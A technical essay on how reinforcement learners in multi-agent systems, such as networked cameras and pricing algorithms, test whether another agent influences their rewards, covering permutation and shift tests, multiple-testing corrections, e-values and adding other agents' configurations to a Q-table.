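An ε-greedy learner knows its own action probabilities, so B could send its probabilities to A along with its configuration. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) addresses a similar problem in experiments where the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions. The method generates alternative stimulus sequences that take this dependence into account, then compares the real result with the results for those sequences.

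In Harris's simulated brain recordings, a test that compared the real behavioural variable with newly generated random ones worked well despite the slow drifts. Its p-values were evenly distributed when there was no link and close to zero when there was one.

However, randomisation reduces reward. Suppose robot B in the box task has learned to push, and A always pushes. If B chooses at random in 66% of steps, it pulls in 33%, and both robots lose their reward each time it pulls. If it chooses at random in only 5% of steps, it pulls in 2.5%.

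Suppose B's pulls also lower a nearby robot's average reward by 0.1, that robot's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and steps are independent. At the higher level of randomness, the nearby robot would need about 900 steps for an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% level, and B would pull about 300 times. At the lower level, it would need about 8,000 steps, but B would pull only about 200 times. Exploring less makes detection much slower but reduces the total loss.

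### Conditioning on observations and the past

Conditioning doesn't require any agent to act differently. In the rush-hour example, A only has to record the traffic. To account for repetition, it can also compare steps in which its own previous reward and C's previous configuration were the same. Lowe and colleagues say that a measure of causal influence must hold constant everything that could affect both quantities. In their game, holding the payoff table constant was enough because earlier rounds didn't affect the current one. But camera A may not know what C saw, and each added condition leaves fewer steps in each group.

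*D3HRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of check for a single agent in games based on Minecraft and a simple grid. In one task, the same action can lead to both wood and stone three steps later, and the agent's supply of wood tends to persist. The method's first stage can therefore mistake wood for a cause of stone. The second stage calculates how much information wood provides about stone when the known causes of both stay fixed. It rejects the link if the result is below 0.05, a threshold chosen in a separate experiment. If a link passes at several delays, the method keeps the shortest delay.

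In a task with delays of up to four steps, the resulting map of causes contained 2 errors on average, compared with 24 for an earlier method that neither models delays nor filters out spurious links. Even when every effect took a single step, the map had 3.4 errors rather than 21.4, so better handling of delays doesn't fully explain the improvement. In a simpler task, the earlier method made only one error, which left little to improve. The method assumes that the data include all the relevant causes, and it performs poorly when delays vary at random.

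Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025) point out in *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference* that, with several learners, the relations change as the agents learn and the number of possible links grows quickly. In their approach, each agent learns its own causal model and treats its actions as interventions, or deliberate changes to the system. An action is as informative as a random intervention only if the agent chose it independently of the other causes of its reward. If A points north because it sees objects there, its rewards for pointing north partly reflect the objects' arrival.

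Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate what a team changes from what its opponents or the environment change. A neural network predicts the next state. The method then replaces one agent's action, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much the prediction changes for each component of the state. It sorts the components into those that respond strongly and those that respond weakly. The team can still influence the weakly responding components after a delay, as when its movement changes where its opponents go two steps later.

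The method did better than several others in simulated battles, including those against opponents with unfamiliar strategies, but this is only indirect evidence that it sorts the components correctly. Because it always divides the components into two groups, it labels some as responsive even if the differences between them are just prediction errors. It also fixes the groups after the first 10% of training, so it can't correct an early mistake.

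### Mistaking another agent's effect for one's own

Correlated behaviour can also hide a real influence. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose pricing algorithms ignored each other. Each firm had 91 possible prices and learned from its own profits, favouring prices that had done well or that it had rarely tried. The demand for its product was

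demand = 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

With no production costs, two competing firms that understood this would each charge 0.40, and a monopoly selling both products would charge 0.80. The simulated firms ended up near the competitive price when random noise in the profits was large and near the monopoly price when it was small, although neither could see the other's prices.

With little noise, the two algorithms had similar experiences and tried similar prices at the same time. Their prices were within one cent of each other in 69% of simulations, compared with 3% when the noise was large. If the rival's price always equals the firm's own, demand seems to be 0.48 − 0.3 × price, and the most profitable price is then 0.48/0.6, or 0.80. The firm treats its rival's influence as part of the effect of its own price. It seems to lose only a third as many customers from a price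 increase as it would if the rival's price stayed the same, because the rival's simultaneous increase brings some of them back.

When both firms instead chose a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the price with the highest average profit so far, they reached the competitive price at every noise level. Sometimes only one firm needs to randomise. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) describes firms whose discounts coincide, for example because employees have more time to change prices on quiet days. If either firm sets its prices completely at random, the correlation between their prices disappears.

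*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that learners that explore independently can still become linked if they explore rarely. While both cooperate, each sees almost only what cooperation earns when the other also cooperates, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. The error persists when both change their behaviour at nearly the same time.

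A single period of random behaviour at the start may not be enough either. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied firms that first set independent random prices and then repeatedly chose the best price according to their own past sales. If both firms' early prices were similar and on the same side of the competitive price, their later prices moved in the same direction and stayed correlated, and both firms ended up charging more than the competitive price. In two other 2026 studies that Baek and colleagues discuss, firms kept making small random price changes, and prices settled at the competitive level as long as those changes were independent and neither firm imitated the other. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) finds that when firms' experiments are correlated and they ignore their rivals'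 prices, what they learn is biased and can move the market away from the competitive level.

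## How strong must the evidence be before a learner treats another agent as influential?

Suppose camera A has measured how strongly its rewards depend on each component of the other cameras' configurations. Even irrelevant components will mostly score a little above zero, so A needs a rule for which scores to act on. Rudolph and colleagues list several options. A can compare each score with a fixed threshold, rank the agents, compare each real agent's score with that of a notional agent, or calculate a p-value. For cameras that detect influence while they are learning, they also require the real agent's score to exceed the notional agent's by a set factor.

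### Thresholds, rankings and one notional agent

A fixed threshold is unreliable because an irrelevant component's score depends on the length of the record and the number of settings. Suppose A treats a component as influential when its estimated mutual information with A's reward exceeds 0.01 nats, and the reward has two possible values. By the chi-square approximation, after 100 independent steps an irrelevant component with two settings exceeds the threshold about 16% of the time, and an irrelevant pan with 12 angles does so more than 99% of the time. After 1,000 steps, these rates fall to below 0.001% and about 5%. But a longer record won't help A detect a real influence of 0.001 nats, because the estimate will settle near that value, below the threshold.

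Ranking the other cameras doesn't need a threshold, but it always puts one first, even when none of them affect A's rewards. It is useful when at least one is already known to affect A's rewards and the only question is which.

A can compare the winner with a notional agent. A simulates a camera that picks random settings, then calculates the camera's score from the same rewards and with the same buckets. The notional camera has as many settings as the real one, so chance raises both scores by the same amount on average, which solves the main problem with a fixed threshold. But if the real camera is also irrelevant, nothing distinguishes the two, so the real one scores higher half the time. This happened in Rudolph's simulated factory at every delay except the correct one.

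Requiring a p-value of at most 5% is equivalent to setting a threshold on the estimate that falls as the number of steps, N, grows and rises with the number of values the setting can take. If the setting and the reward each have two values, A should act when the estimate exceeds 3.84/(2N) nats, which is 0.019 after 100 steps and 0.0019 after 1,000. For a pan with 12 angles, the threshold is 19.7/(2N) nats, which is 0.098 after 100 steps and 0.0098 after 1,000. In each case, an irrelevant component passes about 5% of the time, provided the steps are independent and the chi-square approximation holds.

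### Beating the notional agent by a factor

Rudolph and colleagues introduced the factor because irrelevant cameras sometimes scored too high during learning. They describe these errors as temporary and say that the errors "can be corrected by using a bigger sample size", but there is no way to identify which detections are false while the system is running. They don't report the size of the factor.

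We can work out how such a rule behaves from standard statistical results. The derivation below is not in their paper, and it assumes independent steps:

1. Let Î_C be the estimated mutual information for an irrelevant camera C, and Î_0 the estimate for a notional camera with the same settings.
2. For large N, 2N·Î_C and 2N·Î_0 each approximately follow a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. They are independent because the two cameras choose their settings independently.
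3. In the ratio Î_C / Î_0, the factor 2N cancels. What remains is the ratio of two independent chi-square variables with equal degrees of freedom, which follows the F distribution with d and d degrees of freedom.

N no longer appears, so the chance that C beats the notional camera by a factor of k doesn't depend on how much data A has. With one degree of freedom it is

P(Î_C > k Î_0) = 1 − (2/π) arctan √k

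The table also gives the results for a component with 12 settings and a two-valued reward, which has 11 degrees of freedom.

| Required factor | Irrelevant component with 2 settings passes | Irrelevant component with 12 settings passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 39% | 13% |
| 10 | 20% | under 0.1% |

To reduce the false detection rate to 5%, A would need a factor of about 161 for the component with two settings and 2.8 for the one with 12. The factor works badly with two settings because the notional camera's score is often almost zero by chance, and even a tiny score is then many times larger than it.

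More data helps A detect real influence. Suppose the true mutual information between B and A's reward is 0.05 bits, each takes two values, and A requires B's estimate to be at least 10 times the notional agent's. B passes about 57% of the time after 100 steps and about 99% after 1,000, because its estimate settles near 0.05 bits while the notional agent's keeps shrinking. An irrelevant camera passes about 20% of the time in both cases.

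Rudolph and colleagues are right that a bigger sample corrects a ranking that places an irrelevant camera above an influential one. A bigger sample also brings an irrelevant camera's score closer to zero, but the score it must exceed shrinks at the same rate, so the factor rule is no less likely to accept an irrelevant camera.

Conditioning also changes how strict the factor is, because summing over buckets adds their degrees of freedom together. With 32 buckets, a two-valued component has 32 degrees of freedom instead of one, and only about 3% of irrelevant components pass a factor of 2. But for the 12-angle pan and 3,000 steps, the notional camera's total is about 1.9 nats. A real camera typically needs a true influence of about 0.06 nats in every bucket to reach twice that, so A could miss a weaker influence that a p-value would detect. The same factor can therefore be too lenient for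 one component and too strict for another.

These percentages don't apply exactly to the final camera experiments, which used the maximal information coefficient.

### Using many notional agents

A can get a proper p-value by simulating many notional agents instead of one:

1. Calculate the dependency measure for the real agent.
2. Create m notional agents, or m surrogate records, which are copies of the real agent's record with any true link to the reward broken.
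3. Calculate the same measure for each of them, using the same rewards and the same buckets.
4. Count the number b that score at least as high as the real agent.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

If 3 of 99 notional agents score at least as high as camera C, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. With a single notional agent, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2, so outscoring it is only weak evidence of influence. A needs at least 19 notional agents to reach a p-value of 0.05.

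The procedure works with any dependency measure. Rudolph reports that preliminary results with statistical tests in place of dependency measures were not promising, but A can use both. For example, it can compute scores with the maximal information coefficient and use the notional agents to decide how high a score has to be before it treats another agent as influential.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why both 1s are necessary. If the real agent is irrelevant, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the m + 1 agents, so the chance that none of the m notional agents matches it is 1/(m + 1), not zero. If A used b/m instead, with 20 notional agents and a 5% level, it would accept an irrelevant agent whenever b was 0 or 1, which happens in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions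 under which the formula is exact, and notes that adding 1 to both numbers is equivalent to including the original record among the surrogates.

The mistake gets worse when A runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, and none of the genes has any effect. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero from b/m and will count as significant however strict the correction for multiple tests. If A tests 90 components in a six-camera network with 100 surrogates each, about one irrelevant component per round would get a p-value of zero.

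### Surrogates that keep the repetition

A notional agent that picks a new setting at every step is a fair comparison only for a real agent that does the same. If C's two-valued setting and A's reward both have a lag-1 correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, C's estimate is on average about 9.5 times as high as the notional camera's, although neither has any influence. C's estimate is then at least 10 times as high about 49% of the time, so requiring a factor of 10 guards against false detections hardly any better than requiring no factor would if the steps were independent.

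Shuffled copies of C's record have the same fault. A's surrogates should break the link between the two records while keeping the pattern within each. One way is to shift C's record in time. If C's behaviour affects A's reward in the same step, the two records should match better when correctly aligned than when A pairs each reward with C's setting from, say, 200 steps earlier.

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, gives a version with a guaranteed error rate. A cuts r steps from each end of its reward record. It compares the remaining middle part with the corresponding part of C's record, then slides along C's record and repeats the comparison at every shift from r steps earlier to r steps later. If K is the number of comparisons, including the unshifted one, that score at least as high as the unshifted one, A treats

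K / (r + 1)

as its p-value. With r = 19 there are 39 comparisons, and A can flag C at the 5% level only if the unshifted score is higher than all the others.

The test divides by r + 1 rather than 2r + 1, the total number of comparisons. Neighbouring shifts are nearly identical, so the comparisons aren't independent, and dividing by 2r + 1 could make the true error rate up to twice as high as intended for short records. Dividing by r + 1 prevents this but makes detection harder.

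Harris tried the shift test on pairs of two-valued series with 300 steps. Each series switched to a random state with probability 0.1 per step, which gives a lag-1 correlation of 0.9. When the series were independent, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for tables of counts, usually found a link anyway. The shift test found a link in 10 of 1,000 simulations. When the series tended to switch to the same state together, the shift test detected the link in 869 of 1,000 simulations.

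Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently developed the same shift test. They compared it with several other surrogate methods and a parametric test on simulated pairs of unrelated series. In stationary systems, meaning those whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, the shift test never exceeded a 5% false detection rate, while each of the other methods did in at least one system. But in a simple linear system with a real link, the shift test generally detected the link less often than the alternatives.

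If a designer can repeat the training run, C's records from the other runs can also serve as surrogates, as in the earlier check for shared trends. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes testing as relatively easy with about 20 or more independent trials that have no systematic differences. Here, 19 other runs would be enough for a p-value of 0.05.

### When shifted records mislead

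A shifted record is useful only if the shift is long enough. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) warns that small shifts leave a repetitive signal almost unchanged, and that a short recording may not allow enough larger ones. *Assessment of resampling methods for causality testing* draws its shifts at random from between 5% and 95% of the record's length. For a record of 10,000 steps, the shortest shift is 500 steps, which is plenty for the cameras above. For a record of 100 steps, it is only 5 steps, which leaves a correlation of 0.59 between the shifted and original settings.

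Circular shifting moves the steps that fall off one end of the record to the other end. This places C's first and last settings next to each other, which can create a jump that never happened. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) show in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that the error from circular shifts is still small if both records are stationary, their memory is short compared with their length, and the dependency measure isn't dominated by a few steps.

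Trends cause a more serious problem. Suppose A's rewards and C's tendency to point north both rise steadily as the cameras learn, with no random variation around the trends. The correlation between the two records is then 1. If A shifts C's record in a circle by a quarter of its length, the correlation drops to about −0.13, and if A shifts it by half its length, the correlation is −0.5. The unshifted record always matches best, so C gets the lowest possible p-value even though it has no influence.

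The test by Harris and by Yuan and Shou requires only the series that A shifts to be stationary. A can therefore shift C's record safely if C has finished learning, even if A hasn't, but the guarantee doesn't apply if both are still learning. Yuan and Shou show that A can remove a known, deterministic trend from the record, shift what remains and then restore the trend, but a learner may not know which part of another agent's behaviour is trend.

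Shifts also can't help when two agents switch back and forth in step. Shifting C's record by two steps leaves it identical, so the unshifted record never stands out from the shifted ones. A avoids a false detection but would miss a real influence that followed the same pattern.

Finally, surrogates of this kind can't rule out a common cause. If A and C both respond to rush hour, C's real record lines up with the traffic but the shifted copies don't, so C can get a low p-value even if it has no influence. To rule out the traffic, A would need to compare C with imaginary cameras that see what C saw and choose the way C would.

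### Testing many components at once

Each camera in the six-camera network tests 15 components. If none of them matter and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false detection at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

Rudolph and colleagues simulated a scenario in which five pairs of cameras influence each other, which leaves 60 of the network's 90 components irrelevant. Learners testing at the 5% level would wrongly accept about three of those 60 as influential in each round.

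As another safeguard, each camera in that experiment could add only its highest-ranked component after each calculation. This limits the camera to one mistaken addition at a time, and an influential component that has not yet been added will usually rank first. But once the camera has added every influential component, the one that ranks first must be irrelevant, and only the factor can keep it out. Without conditioning, at least one of 15 irrelevant two-valued components would pass about 96% of the time with separate notional agents and a factor of 10.

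The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Camera A would act on a component only if its p-value was at most 0.05/15, or 0.0033. This keeps the chance of any false detection among the 15 at or below 5%, even if the tests are related, as long as each p-value is valid. The stricter threshold also requires more surrogates, because the lowest possible p-value with m surrogates is 1/(m + 1). Camera A would need at least 299 for each component. Limiting the chance of any false detection in the whole network to 5% would require at least 1,799 for each.

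Under the Bonferroni correction, one wrong detection among twenty correct ones counts as much as one wrong detection on its own. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict criterion, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false detections among all detections. To apply it, A sorts its p-values from lowest to highest and compares the k-th one with k × 0.05/15. A then accepts every component up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

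Suppose A's five lowest p-values are as follows, and the other ten are all above 0.09:

| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni accepts one component and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of detections that are false to 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. If no component matters, every detection is false, so it limits the chance of any detection to 5%, as Bonferroni does. It accepts more components than Bonferroni only when there seem to be real influences, which suits a learner that can tolerate an occasional unnecessary component in its state.

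Testing several delays also multiplies the number of tests. A must not pick the delay with the strongest correlation and test only that one, because it would be testing a pattern it had chosen for being strong. In a simulation by Yuan and Shou with 400-step records, one series affected the other after two steps. Testing only for an immediate effect, or only for a delay of four steps, usually missed the link. Testing every delay from zero to four with a Bonferroni correction detected it 88% of the time, even though the stricter limit required cutting 99 steps from each end of the record.

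### Checking again and again

The longer a learner keeps testing during operation, the more likely it is to mistake an irrelevant agent for an influential one at least once. Rudolph's cameras recalculated their scores from a sliding window of the latest 3,000 or 10,000 steps so that they could notice when an influence appeared or disappeared. A run of 150,000 steps contains 50 separate windows of 3,000. If A tests one irrelevant component at the 5% level in each window, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false detection is 92%.

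Using the whole record for each test lowers the overall false detection rate, since successive tests then share most of their data, but ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level still give a rate of about 19%. The rate approaches 100% as checks continue. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) demonstrates the increase with two unrelated groups that have the same 10% success rate. When the researchers repeated Fisher's exact test after every new pair of observations, up to 1,000 pairs, its false detection rate quickly rose above 5%.

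A could plan the number of checks in advance and apply a Bonferroni correction across all of them. With 15 components and 50 checks, each p-value would have to be below 0.00007. A could instead use a test that allows any number of checks.

### Betting on the other agent's choice

Such tests use e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis, that the other agent has no influence, is true. It works like the payout from a $1 bet that is fair or unfavorable when there is no influence.

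In the box task, suppose A always pushes and B tosses a fair coin to choose between PUSH and PULL. A starts with an imaginary capital of 1. After each step, A uses its reward to guess what B did, PUSH if the reward was 1 and PULL if it was 0, and then checks B's message. A correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. If B had no influence, the reward would not help A guess, and the average multiplier would be (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. Because B does have influence, every guess is correct, and after eight steps the capital is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6.

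A can declare an influence as soon as its capital reaches 20. If B has no influence, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/20, however often A checks. *Safe Testing* (2019) explains why this guarantee holds under any rule for deciding when to stop. In the repeated simulation with a 10% success rate, the false detection rate of the e-value tests stayed within its limit. A can also combine e-values with a Bonferroni correction, which raises the required capital to 300 for each of its 15 components.

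The size of the bets strongly affects whether A detects a real influence, but it doesn't affect the false detection rate. If A's guesses are right only 60% of the time, multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 make the capital shrink in the long run. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the capital grows by about 2% per step and typically reaches 20 after about 150 steps. A doesn't know the strength of the influence in advance, so it has to use earlier steps to learn how much to bet.

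B doesn't have to toss a fair coin, but A must know B's probabilities to offer a fair bet. B can report them, as in Harris's martingale test, and the bet then stays fair for the same reason, even if B's behaviour is repetitive or has a trend.

*Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) builds a general version of this. For each batch of data, the test redraws one variable from its known distribution given the recorded circumstances, compares the real data with the redrawn data, and converts the difference into a bet. For camera A, the redrawn data would come from a notional B that sees the same traffic as the real B and follows the same policy. This comparison can rule out a common cause, provided the recorded circumstances include that cause.

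Other versions relax some of these requirements. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) handles two-valued outcomes in separate groups, which suits a robot that groups its data by whether it chose PUSH or PULL. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) allows the data's distribution to drift over time. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) is designed for cases where A must estimate B's probabilities as it goes, but it assumes independent observations. Knowing B's actual probabilities helps A more than applying a more sophisticated test to a repetitive record.

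### How much longer the learner has to wait

Every protection against false detections makes real influences harder to detect. For example, if B points north in half of the steps and south in the other half, a weak influence of 0.001 nats on A's two-valued reward could mean that A earns a reward in 52.2% of steps when B points north and 47.8% when B points south.

In the presence of a real influence I, 2N times the estimate approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which the influence shifts upwards by 2NI. For an 80% chance of detection with one degree of freedom, A needs

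N ≈ (z + 0.84)² / (2I)

where z is the number of standard deviations that the significance level requires, 1.96 for a single test at 5% and 2.94 for 15 tests with Bonferroni.

| Number of tests | Steps needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,900 |
| 15, one camera's components | 7,100 |
| 90, the whole network | 9,200 |
| 150, one camera's components at ten delays | 9,800 |

Correcting for 15 tests raises the number of steps by about 80%. If robot A still used 3,900 steps with the correction, its chance of detecting the influence would fall from 80% to 45%. Going from 15 to 150 tests requires only 38% more steps. The extra wait hardly matters when the influence is strong. By the same approximation, robot A needs about 18 steps to detect robot B in the box task with one test, and 33 with a correction for 15.

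These figures assume independent steps. If the setting and the reward both have a lag-1 correlation of 0.9, a learner needs about 68,000 recorded steps to match the evidence from 7,100 independent ones. That is nearly half of the 150,000 steps the six simulated cameras took to learn their whole task.

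## What happens when a learner adds another agent's configuration to its state?

Once camera A has enough evidence that B's pan affects A's rewards, it can start choosing its direction based on where B points. Rudolph and colleagues do this by integration, which means adding B's pan to the state A uses to make decisions.

### Splitting the table

If the new component has k possible values, each state s in A's Q-table becomes k states, s′₁ to s′ₖ. A copies its old Q-values into all of them:

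Q(s′ᵢ, a) := Q(s, a) for every i and every action a

Ordinary Q-learning then continues on the larger table. In the two-man saw example, robot A values PUSH and PULL at 0.5 each while it ignores robot B. After integration, A has one state for "B pushes" and one for "B pulls", and both start with those values. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, after 20 tries of pushing in each state, the value of pushing rises to about 0.94 when B pulls and falls to about 0.06 when B pushes. A can then choose the action opposite to B's.

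CQ-learning adds only the combinations in which rewards changed, whereas this method splits every state, even those where B makes no difference. In those states, the copied values are already correct, so A loses nothing when the split happens.

### The price of an irrelevant component

Suppose A adds a component of camera C, which has no effect on A's rewards. If A starts with 72 states, adding C's 12-position pan raises the total to 864, and adding C's tilt and zoom as well raises it to 5,184. The table below assumes 27 actions per state, as in the three-camera experiments.

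| A's state includes | States | Table entries | Average updates per entry in 250,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own configuration | 72 | 1,944 | 129 |
| Also C's pan | 864 | 23,328 | 11 |
| Also C's tilt and zoom | 5,184 | 139,968 | 1.8 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry needs 22 updates to cover 90% of the distance to its true value. If C's pan spreads updates evenly across 12 copies of the entry, A must try the same action in the same configuration about 264 times to bring every copy that far.

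Copying avoids most of this repeated learning if A makes the mistake late. For example, if an entry has already reached 0.9 and its true value is 1, all 12 copies start at 0.9. If A makes the mistake in its first few thousand steps, it has learned little that it can copy and has to learn nearly everything 12 times.

The copies don't stay identical, because each one changes only in response to the rewards A receives while C is in the corresponding position. Suppose the rewards for an action have a standard deviation of σ and are independent, and γ = 0. After each of two copies has had m updates, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

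σ √[ 2α/(2 − α) × (1 − (1 − α)²ᵐ) ]

With α = 0.1, this is 0.14σ after one update and 0.30σ after ten, and it levels off at 0.32σ. If two of A's actions are almost equally good, noise alone may make A prefer one when C points north and the other when C points south.

With a fixed learning rate, each copy is eventually no noisier than the original entry would have been, but A still adapts more slowly. If B changes its behaviour, A has to correct 12 entries instead of one, and some of them may be out of date for a long time. If A instead averages all the rewards it has received for each entry, each copy's error from noise is also about 3.5 times as large, because it has a twelfth of the data.

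### Undoing an integration

Rudolph and colleagues reverse a wrong integration by merging the split states and averaging their Q-values:

Q(s, a) = (1/k) Σ Q(s′ᵢ, a)

Their printed formula leaves out the factor 1/k, although the text describes an average. Without that factor, 12 copies that each have a value of 0.9 would merge into an entry of 10.8 instead of 0.9.

If C is irrelevant, merging also averages out much of the noise. A plain average gives a copy that A hasn't updated for 50,000 steps as much weight as one it updates constantly, so weighting the copies by how often A has recently updated them might be better. Merging does more harm if A was right to integrate C's configuration. In the saw task, values near 1 and 0 would average to about 0.5, and A would have to relearn the difference.

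Besides limiting mistakes, the rule that each camera adds only its top-ranked component per round slows the growth of the table.

Rudolph and colleagues don't say how a camera would discover that an earlier integration was wrong. Their cameras stop testing components they have already added, so the original test can't reveal the mistake. A could compare the split states with each other. If the same action is best for every position of C, or the differences are no larger than noise would produce, A can merge the states with little risk.

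### Waiting for each other

To use B's current configuration, A must wait until B chooses it. If B has also added A's configuration, each waits for the other and neither acts. The same can happen in a longer loop of agents, so Rudolph and colleagues say the system must check at every integration that the links don't form a cycle. Delayed influences don't cause this problem, because A has already recorded B's configuration from five steps ago.

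So when two agents influence each other, only one can respond to the other's current choice. This is enough for the saw, because B can choose freely and A can do the opposite.

In the six-camera network, the pairs that influence each other form a chain, 1–2–4–3–5–6. If each pair is linked in only one direction, the real links can't form a cycle, but a false link can create one. Suppose camera 1 has wrongly added camera 6, while camera 2 waits for 1, 4 for 2, 3 for 4 and 5 for 3. Camera 6 then can't add camera 5, which does influence it, because that would complete the cycle.

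Avoiding cycles doesn't guarantee good coordination. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) gives an example with three agents that share a reward and each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. If all are choosing 1, no agent can improve the result by switching alone. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and agent 3 sees agent 2's, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow. But if agent 2 sees the choices of agents 1 and 3, the team can stay at 1.2, because agent 3 can't see when agent 1 switches.

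Ding and colleagues prove a condition that rules this out for teams whose total value is a sum of terms for pairs of agents. The agents choose in a fixed order, and each must see the choice of every earlier agent that shares a term with it or with any agent still to choose. In a chain, each agent needs to see only the one before it. If the terms in the six cameras' total reward formed such a chain, each camera could find the best joint behaviour with at most one other camera's configuration in its state, or 5,184 states, but the cameras would have to choose one after another.

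### How much integration improved rewards

In the three-camera scene with objects on all sides, independent learners failed to coordinate. When Rudolph and colleagues added all of B's components to A's state from the start, the reward reached about 25 after 250,000 steps, which they describe as optimal. Cameras that detected and added components while learning reached a similar reward more slowly. Copying Q-values helped little here because the correct values depended on B in every state, so A had to change all the copies.

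In the six-camera scene, adding other cameras' configurations to the state raised the average reward from about 2 to above 3. The independent learners got stuck as exploration declined because each kept returning to the single configuration that had worked best on average. The cameras that added components while learning performed almost the same whether they used 3,000 or 10,000 samples for detection.

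The benefit depends heavily on which component the learner adds. In *A Mutual Influence-based Learning Algorithm*, Rudolph and colleagues extended the state by hand and ran each version 20 times for 500,000 steps. Without cooperation, the system scored about 83. Adding only the other camera's pan raised the score to about 225, while adding only its tilt gave about 90, even though the tilt had the second-highest measured influence. Most runs with the tilt alone never found a good strategy.

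Adding another agent's tilt and zoom to a learner's state, as well as its pan, slowed learning between about 150,000 and 300,000 steps, but small improvements came faster afterwards. So even components with real influence can hinder learning more than they help it for a long time.

None of these experiments measured how much a false integration harms learning, because none deliberately added an irrelevant component. The publications don't report how often false integrations happened across runs, though the article says the safeguards probably catch most of them, and Rudolph's thesis calls them very unlikely. The thesis shows the links from one six-camera run after 200,000 steps. The five links, with 11 components in total, matched the five pairs of cameras that really influence each other, so none was false.

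High rewards can't settle the question either, because a camera with an irrelevant component in its state can still learn the best behaviour given enough time. The similar results with 3,000 and 10,000 samples could mean that false integrations were rare in both cases, or that they did little harm.

### Integration changes what the learner measures

After a learner correctly adds another agent's configuration to its state, that agent's influence becomes harder to detect. Suppose robot B chooses at random between pushing and pulling the saw, and robot A has learned to do the opposite. If A never explores, it always earns a reward of 1, so the mutual information between B's action and A's reward is zero. Conditioning on A's action doesn't help, because whenever A pushes, B is pulling. A learner that removed components with low scores would therefore remove B's configuration and lose the coordination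 it had learned.

Exploration preserves some of the evidence. If A acts at random in 10% of steps, it chooses wrongly in 5%, and the conditional mutual information is about 0.29 bits, down from one bit before A learned to respond to B. If A runs the test only on data from its exploratory steps, where its action doesn't depend on B's, the conditional mutual information returns to one bit.

A false integration can have the opposite effect, creating a link that seems to justify it. Suppose A earns 0.6 on average in one configuration and 0.5 in another, and noise has led it to choose the better one when C points north and the worse one when C points south. A's rewards are now higher when C points north, so a test will find a link between C and those rewards unless it conditions on A's own configuration. As in the earlier example where B tracked C by mistake, C has an influence only because of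 the error, and that influence would disappear if A merged the states.

Rudolph and colleagues tested how well A could still detect B's influence when A's state included all of B's configuration components from the start. As exploration declined, the results were similar to those for independent learners, and were especially bad for the maximal information coefficient and distance correlation. This is a concern for the experiments in which cameras added components while learning, because those experiments used the maximal information coefficient, according to Rudolph's thesis.

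Real influences can also disappear, for example if a fault limits a camera's pan so that its view no longer overlaps with its neighbour's. To catch such changes, Rudolph recommends starting with a short sliding window and lengthening it if the learner finds nothing. Retesting components already in the state would work best with exploratory steps.

### Setting the threshold by what an error costs

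A fixed 5% significance level ignores how much A stands to gain or lose. A better threshold follows from three quantities: the probability p, before looking at the data, that a component is worth adding, the gain G from a right integration, and the loss L from a wrong one. The derivation has three steps:

1. Let q be the probability that the component is worth adding, given the evidence. Integration pays on average if qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently if q/(1 − q) > L/G.
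2. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more probable the evidence is if the component is worth adding than if it is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) = Λ × p/(1 − p).
3. Combining the two, A should integrate the component if

Λ > (L/G) × (1 − p)/p

Suppose one component in ten is worth adding. Adding a useful component would raise A's reward by 0.2 per step over the remaining 100,000 steps, so G is 20,000. Adding a useless one would lower it by 0.1 per step, so L is 10,000. To justify adding a component, the evidence must be at least L/G × 9 = 4.5 times as probable if the component has a useful influence as if it has none.

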